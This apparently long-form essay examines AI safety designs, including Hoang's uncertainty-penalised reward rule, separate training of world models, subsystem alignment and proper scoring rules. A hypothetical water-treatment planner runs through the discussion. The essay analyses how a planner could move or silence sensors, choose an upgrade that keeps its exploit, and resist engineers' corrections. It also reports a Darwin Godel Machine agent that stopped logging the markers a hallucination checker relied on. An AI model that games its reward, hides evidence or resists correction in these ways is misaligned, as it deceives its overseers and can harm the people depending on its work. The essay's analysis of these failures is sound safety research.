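Hoang would let the planner see all the data, because an influential agent with restricted information could do harm without foreseeing it. He also assumes that the planner interprets the data much as the world model does. This makes the reward rule harder to design, because a planner with as much information as the world model may be able to find the world model's errors and exploit them.

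### What the reward has to buy

Hoang worries that using the evaluator's expected score as the reward could lead to more than a misplaced sensor. A powerful enough planner might find that the best use of all the Earth's resources is to keep the other parts deceived.

He concludes that the reward rule must both convey the evaluator's scores and leave the planner better off when the data, the world model and the evaluator are reliable. Ideally, the planner would prefer those parts to have more computing power than it has itself, especially in the long run.

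El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work on Goodhart's law suggests why occasional maintenance may not be enough. Their rough heuristic for power-law errors is that the smallest fraction of options anyone should select equals the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. A planner that becomes ten times as selective therefore needs a measure with a tenth of the error. This is a reason to upgrade the measuring parts whenever the planner improves, because the old measure may no longer be safe to optimise.

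Hoang's main suggestion is to penalise the uncertainty that the world model reports. He traces this uncertainty to three causes, each of which the planner could do something about:

- The data may be scarce or unreliable, so the reward should rise with their reliability.
- The world model may draw bad inferences, so the reward should rise with the quality of its inferences. This requires some way of estimating that quality, such as a rival program that tries to catch its mistakes.
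- The world model may fail to pass its findings on completely to the evaluator, so the reward should rise as communication between them improves.

The evaluator should also estimate how reliable its own scores are. When this estimate is low, the reward rule should encourage the planner to give the evaluator more computing power.

Hoang describes all this in words. The simplest formula that fits the description is

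R = S − k × U

where S is the estimated score, U is the reported uncertainty in the same points, and k is a weight that the designers choose. U might be the standard deviation of the possible scores, for instance.

He also suggests that the reward rule could give high rewards for proofs that the planner has behaved correctly, using methods from computer science that let a weak checker verify the work of a much stronger machine. He hopes this would make the planner transparent, though he says it is unclear how to do it. Another of his ideas is for the reward rule to show the planner how much its reward would change if, say, the data became slightly more reliable, so that the planner would not have to discover by trial that better sensors increase its reward.

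Hoang says that it is not straightforward to see how a reward rule could create these incentives, and that the correctness of a world model may be hard to estimate. His roadmap leaves open the technical design of the extra signals and the weight on uncertainty. He explains that this weight matters because better data and more careful computation use resources that could have gone into the work itself, so the reward rule has to balance accuracy against that work.

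The roadmap specifies what a reward rule should achieve and suggests some ingredients, but doesn't supply the rule. In a summary of their 2019 book on AI safety, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the design of such rewards perhaps the most critical and most neglected challenge in making AI beneficial. They compare an agent that hacks its reward with a person who takes drugs. An agent with the right rewards would have an incentive to protect the mechanism that produces them, and even to improve it.

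### The uncertainty penalty at the water plant

Suppose the plant now has several sensors in the outlet pipe, and k is 1. The planner can still treat the water fully, or treat only what the sensors detect. It can also move one sensor to the tank of clean water, either leaving the other sensors running or silencing them. The figures are again invented.

| Option | Estimated score | Reported uncertainty | Reward |
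|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Selective treatment | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Moving one sensor | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Moving one sensor and silencing the others | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The penalty works against crude tampering. If one sensor is moved to the clean tank and the rest stay in the outlet pipe, the readings conflict, the reported uncertainty rises to 4, and moving one sensor falls from first place to last among the options. A sensible world model would probably lower its estimate too, but the example keeps it at 10 to isolate the penalty's effect. For any k above two thirds, the planner ranks moving one sensor below full treatment. Nobody needs to identify the false reading, because the conflict alone raises the uncertainty.

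Under selective treatment, however, the sensors agree with one another while lead flows through the pipe, because they all respond to bacteria and none respond to lead. The reported uncertainty is therefore the same as for full treatment, and selective treatment keeps its 1-point advantage whatever the value of k.

The penalty can only reflect the uncertainty that the world model estimates. In the earlier example of the fouled sensor, the world model would estimate a standard deviation of about 15 points, when the correct figure was about 25. The fouling made the world model less accurate but didn't raise the penalty.

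In the last row of the table, the penalty does harm. Without it, moving one sensor earns 10 points whether or not the planner silences the others, but with it, the planner gains by silencing them. Silencing them beats selective treatment by 1 + k, so a designer who raises k to punish tampering more severely also raises the reward for tampering that leaves no trace.

Designers should build the world model to become less certain when its sensors go silent. If it reported an uncertainty above 3 whenever readings were missing, silencing the sensors would earn less than full treatment at k = 1. But the planner could then carry all the sensors to the clean tank, where they would all work and agree, so the world model would have no missing readings or conflict to report. Or the planner could leave the sensors alone and overwrite the world model's reported uncertainty.

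The reward rule is also vulnerable to tampering. Nothing in R = S − k × U rewards the planner for leaving the formula alone, and a planner able to rewrite it could set k to zero or give itself a large reward. Hoang relies on other defences against this, including cryptographic signatures on rewards and many redundant copies of the reward rule.

Even an honest planner may respond to the penalty in ways nobody wanted, because it can become more certain about the world by making the world simpler as well as by observing it better. Suppose running the plant at half capacity has a true score of 6.5 and leaves nothing uncertain. At k = 2, full treatment earns 8 − 2 = 6, so the planner halves the water supply and leaves the town worse off.

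### Will the planner buy a better sensor?

Hoang wants the planner to improve the other parts, and not merely to leave them alone. Suppose a better sensor costs 1 point an hour to run and cuts the reported uncertainty from 1 to 0.25. A planner that treats the water fully compares

- without the sensor: 8 − k
- with the sensor: 7 − 0.25k

and buys it if k is above 4/3. At k = 1, it would earn 6.75 with the sensor and 7 without, so it keeps the old equipment. At k = 2, it would earn 6.5 with the sensor and 6 without, so it buys.

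At first sight, then, the designers only have to set k high enough. But a planner that exploits the blind spot faces different choices. If the new sensor detects lead, the estimated score of selective treatment falls from 9 to its true value of 5, and the sensor costs a further point. At k = 2, the possibilities are these:

| Treatment | Equipment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Old sensors | 6 |
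| Full | New sensor that detects lead | 6.5 |
| Selective | Old sensors | 7 |
| Selective | New sensor that detects lead | 3.5 |
| Selective | New sensor that misses lead | 7.5 |

A planner already earning 7 from selective treatment will not buy the sensor that detects lead, because with the sensor it could earn at most 6.5, by switching to full treatment. So the planner has no incentive to upgrade in the case where the upgrade would expose a fault.

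Raising k above about 2.67 makes buying the sensor that detects lead and treating the water fully more rewarding than selective treatment with the old sensors. But the planner can earn even more by buying a sensor that measures bacteria more precisely and still misses lead, as the last row of the table shows. This sensor reduces the reported uncertainty just as much and leaves the planner's exploit intact. Selective treatment with it earns 8 − 0.25k, while full treatment with the sensor that detects lead earns 7 − 0.25k. Whatever the value of k, the planner will therefore choose the upgrade that lowers the world model's reported uncertainty without correcting its error about lead.

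So far, the example has covered one hour at a time. In Hoang's scheme, the planner maximises its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and this makes it more willing to invest. Suppose each hour's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous hour's, and the sensor has a single purchase price with no running cost. At k = 1, the sensor saves 0.75 points every hour, which adds up to 7.5 points after discounting, so a planner that treats the water fully would pay up to that much for it. But counting future rewards also makes tampering a better investment. Moving one sensor and silencing the others earns 3 points an hour more than full treatment, so the planner would pay up to 30 points for the means to do it.

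In the single-hour example, a plant that already treats its water fully has a true score of 8 without the new sensor and 7 with it. Buying the sensor makes sense only if better readings help somebody act better, such as by repairing a filter sooner. A planner rewarded only by estimated score already gains from information that would improve its own decisions. The penalty gives it an extra reward for certainty, whether or not anyone uses the information.

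That extra reward might be justified, because accurate readings also help the engineers check the planner, and the estimated score doesn't include that benefit. The designers should then set k according to the value of being able to check the planner, which they would have to estimate separately. If k is too low, the sensors decay, and if it is too high, the plant spends too much of its budget on instruments.

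### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

Hoang anticipates part of this difficulty, which he calls the upgrade problem. The planner is likely to build the new versions of the other parts, and it may build them to serve its own reward. A new part might behave well until it had joined the system. Once enough such parts had joined, they could take over and give the planner unlimited rewards. Hoang suggests making the code of new parts open and having an AI test them for back doors, but he regards the problem as largely unexplored.

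The planner at the water plant doesn't need a back door. The sensor that misses lead meets its specifications, and a test for malicious code would find nothing wrong with it. The fault is that the planner chose that sensor over the other one.

It is doubtful that self-upgrading should be called corrigibility. Soares and colleagues defined the word by an agent's response to outside correction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels. In all three accounts, the correction comes from outside the agent, whereas under programmed corrigibility the agent finds the fault, chooses the remedy and carries it out itself.

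A planner rewarded for keeping its parts in order would have some reason to repair broken safety measures, as Soares and colleagues require. But it could also resist every change the engineers asked for. Suppose they want to remove the expensive new sensor because the plant needs the money for pipes. If the sensor's running cost doesn't count against the planner's reward, the planner loses 0.75k points an hour once the sensor is gone, so it has an incentive to stop them. A planner that treats selectively also loses points if they install the sensor that detects lead. In both cases the sensors fail the test for being correctable, which is that no other part gains from preventing a repair.

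Hoang would accept some loss of human control, partly because he thinks people are often the weakest point of a safety system. They can be tired, drunk, careless, bribed or threatened. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that an off switch may itself be a flaw, since a blackmailed engineer or a hacker could use it, and that AI systems should be safe "despite humans". They also doubt that such a switch would be easy to use, since interrupting YouTube's algorithm would probably require convincing a huge fraction of the company's board. Hoang adds that people can't watch a system that processes so much data, and that companies racing one another will drop safety measures that cost too much.

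These are good arguments against trusting one engineer with one switch, but weaker arguments for letting the reward rule decide what counts as an improvement. A bad operator may make a wrong correction, but an error in the reward rule affects every upgrade the planner makes. People also learn things that the planner's sensors miss. A doctor in the town may notice lead poisoning, and the engineers can act on the news even if every instrument at the plant shows clean water. If their corrections no longer count, the plant loses that check. Requiring several people to approve a change would deal with the blackmailed engineer without losing it.

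One way to constrain self-improvement is to require a proof. *Goedel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such rewrites are optimal relative to the limits of what anyone can prove. Those limits don't trouble Schmidhuber, since people can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists.

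In this design, the formal goal the program starts with defines "useful", and the program can't choose its own definition. This is an advantage over a planner that picks upgrades by a loose standard, but a proof only shows that an upgrade serves the goal, even if the goal is a bad one. If the water plant's goal were to maximise S − k × U, a correct proof might show that silencing the sensors was an improvement.

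### Self-improving agents and a scoring pipeline

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several existing agents that modify themselves. The Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure defined over whole family lines of agents. Live-SWE-Agent develops its own tools while working on software problems. These systems do not use the proofs that Schmidhuber required.

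*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports a case much like silencing the sensors. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which produce modified versions of themselves, and scores the new versions with tests. In one experiment, the researchers wanted agents that hallucinated less about their use of tools, such as programs for running code. Special markers in an agent's log showed when it had used a tool, and a checking program used them to detect hallucinations.

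One agent modified itself to stop logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checking program then had nothing to detect, so the agent scored highly even though the hallucination problem remained. Another agent in the same experiment scored 1.67 through honest improvements, so the task did not force agents to cheat.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents during self-modification, which made this kind of cheating less frequent but did not eliminate it. Hoang assumes that a capable planner will eventually guess how its reward works, which would make secrecy a temporary defence at best. A single case can't show how common the problem is, and the experiment didn't reward the agents for accurate logs. But the case does show that a self-modification can raise a score by removing the evidence that the score depends on.

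The experiment also reverses the order of upgrades that Hoang recommends, because it improved the agents but left the tests as the researchers first set them. By the reasoning behind programmed corrigibility, the tests should have improved at least as fast as the agents.

Hoang's later work has focused on the measuring parts. He belongs to the Tournesol Association, whose website collects people's comparisons of YouTube videos and combines them into scores. The software that computes those scores, described in *Solidago* (2022), is the closest thing to a working version of part of the roadmap. It does the evaluator's job of learning from people what they consider desirable, and it has to cope with users who may be untrustworthy. Its developers test it on simulated data, where they know the true scores and can vary the fraction of trustworthy users.

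Tournesol has used the software since September 2023, with over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video has been compared only about eleven times. Some users told the developers that the platform now interprets their answers significantly better, though the developers had not collected feedback systematically.

Solidago has six modules, which its developers made somewhat independent so that outsiders could contribute to them. This makes the evaluator easier for people to correct, since they can improve one module without rebuilding the rest. Solidago still lacks the incentive that Hoang proposed. A planner could in principle earn reward by finding more raters for the videos with the least certain scores, but Solidago has no planner, so people have to improve it.

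## Should beliefs be trained apart from the agent's reward?

Under programmed corrigibility, the planner's reward depends on the condition of the other parts, so the planner gains from influencing how they develop. At the water plant, it used that influence to buy a sensor that missed lead. A different proposal keeps the planner's reward out of the world model's training. The world model learns only from how well its estimates match later evidence.

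### A songbird, a camper and a solar panel

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues for training some parts of an agent separately. His title is a reply to *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver and three colleagues. Byrnes reads that paper as treating reward maximisation as enough to develop abilities such as perception and language.

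He begins with the task of designing a songbird's brain. The brain already has a mechanism that judges how good a song sounds, and the bird learns from reward. The obvious rule is to give more reward for better singing, but the bird must also divide its time between practising and finding food, and practice matters most when it sings badly.

Suppose, for example, that a song earns between 0 and 10 points for its quality, and foraging for the same length of time earns 5. A beginner whose songs earn 2 points will go foraging and never improve. Rewarding improvement doesn't help a slow learner either, because its songs might improve by only a tenth of a point each time.

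Byrnes's solution is to send different rewards to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the voice gets more reward for better songs, and the part that plans the day gets more reward for practising when the songs are worse. Suppose practice gives the planning part 10 points minus the song's quality. A beginner whose songs have a quality of 2 gets 8 points for practising, so it keeps practising. Once its songs reach a quality of 7, practice gives only 3 points, and the bird goes to look for food. Byrnes says songbirds evolved the same solution, and cites work by Fee and Goldberg.

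A bird that could look far enough ahead might need only one reward, because it would practise now to earn more from its songs later. The songbird example therefore shows that separate rewards can help a learner with limited foresight, but not that every agent needs them.

Foresight helps less in Byrnes's second example. He imagines redesigning a human brain so that, whenever it signals that something very bad has happened, the learning process adjusts every connection to make that signal less likely in future. Ned, who has this brain, is camping in the outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The adjustment makes camping there less appealing, as the designer wanted. It also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

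The same thing would happen to a world model trained on the planner's reward. Take the fouled sensor again, where the true chance of contamination after a "clean" reading was about 6.6 per cent. If the world model reports a chance c, the planner's reward, less the 5 points for chemicals, is

R = 100 × (1 − c) − 5

Training the world model to increase R would push c towards zero whatever the data were, because every percentage point taken off the estimate adds a point of reward. Suppose the engineers instead penalise the world model by the squared difference between c and the laboratory's finding, which is 1 for contaminated water and 0 for safe water. The average penalty is then

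0.066 × (1 − c)² + 0.934 × c²

This is lowest when c is 0.066, the true chance. The evaluator's points don't appear in the formula, so the world model gets no extra reward for predicting good outcomes.

Byrnes argues that brains keep a lot of processing away from the main reward signal for this reason. In his account, low-level sensory processing learns only by prediction. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem to do almost no learning. Other regions that help them have their own training signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that endorses Byrnes's work, describes his division of the brain into a subsystem that learns and a mostly hardwired one that steers the learning. Even if this anatomy is right, the protection is only partial, since people sometimes believe what suits them.

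His last example applies the idea to communication. Suppose a highly capable AI system is trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network searches for designs, and another chooses the words for telling people about its work. If both parts learn from the same reward, and that reward leads the system to put too much weight on solar panels, the second part may choose words that manipulate people into helping the project. Byrnes would give the communication part a separate reward, based only on clear and honest communication.

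He says he has no specific plan for this, and the reward would be hard to design. At the water plant, the engineers could rate the planner's daily reports for clarity and honesty, but a misleading report might get a high rating. They could instead reward reports for helping them predict the next laboratory results, which would be harder to fake. Even then, the part that writes the reports could be honest and still mislead them if it had to rely on false information from the planner.

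### Why prediction is easier to correct than action

Byrnes took the distinction between the two kinds of training from Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). Demski describes credit assignment as the problem of using feedback about a whole strategy to improve its parts. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for agents' difficulty in connecting actions with their long-term consequences.

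Predictions are comparatively easy to correct. If the world model puts the chance of contamination at 2.3 per cent and a laboratory sample turns out to be contaminated, the estimate should have been higher. The observation shows which way to adjust the estimate, without anyone having to try other forecasts. Demski calls this getting the correction "for free".

The planner's actions are harder to evaluate. Suppose it adds a certain dose of chemicals and earns a reward of 92.7. A larger dose might have earned 95 or 80, but the planner receives a reward only for the dose it chose. That reward may also owe more to something the planner did hours earlier. Even if the planner could match every reward to the right action, the rewards would not show whether that action was better or worse than the alternatives.

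Demski concludes that the corrections needed for learning to act have to come from something that can already learn. One part of the agent learns to predict, and its predictions are then used to determine which actions the planner should repeat. The predictive part has to be "incorruptible" because the planner's training depends on it. Demski presents this part of the argument as conjecture and calls the whole essay "slightly crazy".

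Actor-critic learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, has this structure. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the total future reward to expect from each state, counting later rewards for less. After each action, the method computes

δ = r + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)

r is the reward just received, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is the discount on future reward. A positive δ means the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Suppose the critic's estimate was 80, the reward is 5, the new estimate is 85 and γ is 0.9. Then δ is 5 + 76.5 − 80, or 1.5, and the actor becomes slightly more likely to repeat the action.

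The critic instead treats δ as an error and moves its old estimate from 80 towards 81.5. If training adjusted the critic to make δ as large as possible, the critic could raise its estimate of the new state from 85 to 100. The action would then get a credit of 15 instead of 1.5, although nothing at the plant had improved. Training the critic for accuracy prevents this, because later rewards would fall short of the inflated estimate and training would lower it.

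However, separate training does not stop the planner from tampering. A critic predicts the agent's reward, which may differ from the outcome the designers wanted. If moving the sensor to the tank of clean water brings more reward, an accurate critic will learn to predict that reward, and the actor will learn to move the sensor. Similarly, a world model trained to predict sensor readings will have very little error once the sensor is in the clean tank, because those readings are easy to predict. Separate training keeps the planner's reward from distorting how the world model learns, but the planner can still influence the data the world model learns from.

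Demski also discusses methods that appear to work without the predictive part. Policy-gradient methods can credit a reward to every action that came before it, which is like paying a chief executive a fixed share of each quarter's profits without knowing whether they deserve it. Many of the corrections are wrong, but the errors cancel out over time as long as the agent keeps returning to the same situations. Evolution also learns without a model, using the reproductive success of each set of genes as feedback, but an animal can't learn anything this way within its lifetime.

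These cases weaken the claim that learning to act always requires a separate predictive part. Developers often train language models by giving a whole answer one score and using it to adjust the probability of every word in the answer. An agent needs prediction more when it learns as it acts and situations seldom repeat.

Methods without a separate predictive part also have less protection against what happened to Ned. A language model first learns to predict text, and later training by reward usually adjusts the same network, including whatever it uses to represent the world. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems. In a later essay, *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he writes that he is thinking of advances that would make reinforcement learning much more central than it was in models like OpenAI's o3.

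### Rules that paid one another

Demski's example of what can go wrong when credit circulates inside an agent comes from classifier systems, which John Holland began working on in the 1970s. These are programs made up of many small rules that act under certain conditions and can activate one another. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes the difficulty of deciding which early rules deserve credit for "setting the stage" for a later success. Each rule has a strength, a number that indicates how useful the rule is to the system.

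The bucket brigade algorithm treats credit like money. A rule that produces a good result receives credit and passes some of it back to the rules that activated it, which do the same in turn. A rule can therefore accumulate a lot of credit by doing something useful early in a long chain, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

The scheme was vulnerable to parasites, rules that collected points for activating useful rules without contributing anything. A simplified example from the water plant, with invented numbers, shows how they could do harm. Suppose rule A reports that the river is muddy, and rule B responds by adding a chemical that clears the water. When this works, B earns 100 points and passes half of them back, in equal shares, to the rules that activated it. If A is the only one, it receives 50 points. It uses 30 to get the sensor reading it needs, so it gains 20.

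If we add rule C, which reports that the river is muddy every day without using a sensor, B divides its 50 points between A and C on muddy days. A receives 25 points but spends 30, so it loses 5, while C keeps all 25. Eventually A runs out of points and drops out. The plant is left with only C's reports, and B wastes chemicals whenever the river is clear.

The system could have avoided this if each rule decided intelligently whom to pay, but the rules were meant to be tiny fragments of a thought process. This difficulty divided researchers. Some stopped trying to credit individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules that succeeded or failed together, an approach known as the Pittsburgh style. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) later returned to the idea of an economy inside a program and tried to design one that credited each module for its own contribution. They wrote that Holland's classifier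 systems had never succeeded in their goal.

Demski thinks that backpropagation, the method neural networks learn by today, passes credit back along chains correctly. It calculates how much a small change in each piece would have changed the result. On a muddy day when A had already activated B, removing C's report would have changed nothing, so C would get no credit.

Correct credit assignment does not solve Ned's problem, though. The bucket brigade credited rules that had done nothing to earn the reward, but the changes to Ned's eyesight really would reduce the bad signal, so a better method of assigning credit would find them faster. The remedy in his case is to stop that signal from reaching his eyesight at all.

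### The costs of a protected world model

Keeping practical concerns out of the world model entirely would make it nearly useless, because there is far too much to predict with limited computing power. The water plant's world model could use that power to forecast the pattern of foam on the river very accurately, so somebody or something has to decide that lead matters more than foam. But Demski worries that any channel through which practical concerns enter the world model can also corrupt it.

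If the planner makes the decision, it can leave lead off the list without falsifying any of the forecasts that remain. Byrnes mentions a possible compromise in the brain, where some higher-level sensory systems seem to have a separate reward for noticing important things, both good and bad. The plant's engineers could similarly reward the world model for investigating anything that might greatly change the estimated score in either direction. This would remove the bias towards good news, but lead would still look unimportant if the evaluator gave no points for avoiding it.

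Training an agent's parts separately can also create conflicts between them. Byrnes describes knowing that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe but turning back anyway because his brainstem treats it as dangerous. An agent trained this way may have similar conflicts, and its planner may act to remove them.

Demski thinks an agent that separately tries to maximise its reward and its accuracy looks like two agents. If it could redesign itself, it might remove the division to pursue one aim. It would then lose the protected beliefs that had made it effective.

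Byrnes replies that an agent can have good reasons to keep parts that don't share its aims. He would be happy to own a copy of the chess program AlphaZero, although it wasn't trained to promote world peace. If he could edit his own brain, he would not retrain his eyesight to maximise the same reward as his decisions, because he wants to see the world as it is.

This reply is convincing if the planner wants something in the world, such as clean water, because it needs accurate beliefs to get it. But a planner that wants only a high reward would gain by corrupting its world model whenever the reward depended on that model's estimates. So whether the division survives depends on what the planner has come to want.

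In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that training by reward does not necessarily produce a desire for reward. He describes an agent that plans according to its desires, and a simple process, which he calls a demon, that edits those desires. When a reward is higher or lower than expected, the demon adjusts the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about. A child who learns to like sweets this way may later learn that certain signals in the brain accompany the pleasure. But the thought of eating sweets already predicts the reward, so there is no error to correct, and the demon does not make the child desire the signals. Byrnes still expects many such agents to want reward to some extent, alongside other things.

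But the same account implies that an agent with desires about the world will by default try to sabotage the demon, because edited desires would lead it to pursue something else. Byrnes would not mind if his taste in ice cream changed, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. A planner that had come to value clean water might therefore keep its world model accurate and still resist the engineers when they tried to make it value saving water in a drought. Byrnes proposes making the agent want the editing to continue, which he suspects would require tools that can look inside the agent well enough to show what it wants.

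### When one part is stronger than another

A planner that wants to corrupt its world model must also be able to. *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), another chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, describes an agent with one part that wants accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the second part becomes too capable relative to the first, it may decide to fool the first. A world model that is too strong might also cause trouble, for instance by making the world easier to predict, though Garrabrant considers this unrealistic.

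Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs to have "robustness to relative scale", meaning that a design should not rely on its parts being similarly powerful. They give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations of real data and another is trained to detect them. Each learns by competing with the other, so training can fail if one becomes too strong for the other to learn from.

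At the water plant, the planner searches for ways to tamper, and the world model has to recognise them. Suppose the world model has a 90 per cent chance of recognising each method, independently of the others, and the planner can tell which methods it would miss. A planner that finds only one method has a 10 per cent chance of success. A planner that finds 20 has an 88 per cent chance that at least one will work. To reduce the second planner's chance to 10 per cent, the world model would have to miss only about one method in 190.

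In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the imagined agent's world model doesn't observe the agent's actions, even though observing them is the easiest way to tell tampering from good work. If the water plant's world model received a copy of every command the planner issued, it would account for the planner having moved the sensor, and the estimated score would drop from 10 to its true value of 2. This safeguard is useful and easy to add, but it works less well against commands that look innocent, such as a maintenance order that leads a contractor to move the sensor.

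Shah's main objection is that parts need not have long-term goals. A part can pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or with only normal strategies. For example, when he writes a blog post, he aims to write a good one without thinking about his overall goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence to make it as good as possible.

The commenter nostalgebraist makes a similar point from experience building machine-learning models at work. Those models can affect the world only through their outputs, which are usually easy to restrict from outside. One model just selects which items to show a user. Nostalgebraist argues that even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it, not much could go wrong as long as the system still produced only the same kind of output.

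YouTube's recommendation algorithm, Hoang's usual example of an influential agent, also selects items to show to users. A narrow output can still have large effects if enough people see it often enough. The world model's output at the water plant might be a single number, but the plant may poison a town if that number is wrong.

David Manheim replied to nostalgebraist that the discussion assumed nobody can give a part the agent's full objective. A part with an incomplete objective may do the wrong thing whether it is clever or stupid. This is true, but the limits that Shah and nostalgebraist describe still reduce the damage, especially for parts that only make estimates. The limits are harder to apply to the planner, because the plant needs it to take a wide range of actions over a long period.

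Relative strength also changes during training, which Byrnes divides into stages in *Reward Is Not Enough*. Early on, the planner is too incompetent to undermine the other parts. Later, if all goes well, it understands how its designers built it and approves. Between these stages there may be a period he calls the Fraught Valley, when the planner can corrupt the other parts and does not yet have a reason not to. Designers can narrow the valley by making the parts harder to corrupt. They can also try to give the planner good motives early and delay its learning about itself. Byrnes thinks this may be possible, but calls it "a terrifying awful mess".

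All this assumes that the designers know which parts the agent has. Training searches through a vast number of possible programs, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that it may find one containing a part with goals of its own. Testing may not reveal such a part. They consider a program that should print 1 forever. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time before they print a 0, and the longest such delay grows faster with the program's length than any computable function. In the worst case, nobody could test a program for long enough to be sure of it. Long programs, including trained neural networks, therefore deserve less trust than short ones.

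### Parts that serve a common purpose

Demski and Garrabrant also see a danger in separate training, because it gives each part its own objective. An agent that builds houses should not create a part that cares only about stairs. They would like the part's goal to "point back" to the main one, so that the part cares about stairs only in the context of houses. But passing on the entire goal would put a second house-building system inside the first. It is also hard to give a part a task without rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that the task is done.

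*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggests that parts may cooperate naturally if their goals are instrumental rather than terminal. An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Someone whose sole terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while getting cocoa powder, they will take care not to break the eggs or ruin the oven, because they will need both later. The instrumental goal comes with unstated constraints against interfering with the rest of the plan.

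The constraints become broader in a restaurant where several chefs all want the business to succeed. A chef baking a cake doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that somebody might need. The chef also puts the eggs back where the others expect to find them, or tells them where the eggs are. The common goal leads the chefs to be predictable, share information and leave resources for others. Wentworth and Lorell note that this closely resembles corrigibility.

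They then ask whether an AI system needs a terminal goal at all. Many different goals require the same resources, such as money or clean plates. A system that avoided interfering with those common needs would mostly stay out of everyone's way, whatever they wanted. They suggest that such a system would be much safer than one with a terminal goal.

Max Harms objected in a comment on the essay that the chefs cooperate because they share the same goals. He saw no reason for a system without a terminal goal to respect agents whose goals are different, and predicted that it would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that the proposal relies on the constraints being similar for many different goals. He argued that the system would build batteries only in ways that didn't obstruct other plans, and would leave them available for others to use.

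Harms found this clearer and liked the idea, but still expected problems. He thought constraints tend to be either so loose that a clever system gets around them or so strict that it can hardly act. A corrigible agent can ask the person in charge when it is unsure, but the proposed system may have no such person. Other commenters doubted that common needs would protect everyone. For example, a chef's care for the kitchen does little for the cockroaches that live there, and the argument seems to fail in warfare, where each side tries to obstruct the other's plans. Wentworth and Lorell propose training a system to work with many copies of itself on shared tasks to see whether the constraints appear, but they report no experiment.

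The argument is stronger for the parts of a single agent, since its designers can give them a common goal. The benefit depends on the goal. If the water plant's parts all worked towards clean water, a world model that cooperated with the planner would report contamination promptly so the planner could deal with it. But if they all worked towards the planner's reward, a cooperative world model would report that the water was clean even when it was contaminated. Until the designers can be confident that the reward tracks clean water, they have good reason to train the world model on accuracy alone.

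## What goes wrong when a part is rewarded for being right?

Training the world model on accuracy alone works only if the penalty for errors has the right form. When the engineers at the water plant squared the difference between its forecast and the laboratory's finding, its best report was the true chance. The plain difference would not have this effect. If the world model puts the chance of contamination at f and the true chance is 0.3, the average penalty is

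0.3 × (1 − f) + 0.7 × f = 0.3 + 0.4 × f

This is lowest when f is zero, so the world model would learn to report that contamination never happens.

A proper scoring rule avoids this. It scores forecasts so that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The two best-known examples are the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

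### Why honesty pays when the forecast changes nothing

The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score after a 1950 article in a meteorology journal, is the squared penalty that the engineers used. For any true chance p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = (f − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when f equals p. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which the forecaster can't reduce by changing its report. The forecaster therefore minimizes its average penalty by honestly reporting p. If the true chance is 0.3, an honest forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that always reports zero has an average penalty of 0.30.

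The logarithmic rule looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. The average penalty is

−p × ln(f) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The slope of the expected logarithmic penalty is (1 − p)/(1 − f) − p/f, which is negative when f is below p, zero when they are equal and positive when f is above p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when f equals p, so the honest report is again the best. The logarithmic rule penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the quadratic rule. A forecaster that gives an event one chance in a thousand receives a penalty of 6.9 if the event happens, whereas the quadratic penalty never exceeds 1. Developers use the logarithmic rule when they train language models to predict text.

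Both derivations treat p as fixed while f varies. John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, writing that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). A prediction that influences the event is called performative. Many useful predictions are performative because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

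### A forecast that empties the tank

Suppose the plant publishes the world model's forecast of the chance that the town's storage tank will run dry the next day. If the forecast is below one half, people use water as usual, and the actual chance is 0.3. If it is above one half, they fill every bath and bucket they own, and the actual chance is 0.98.

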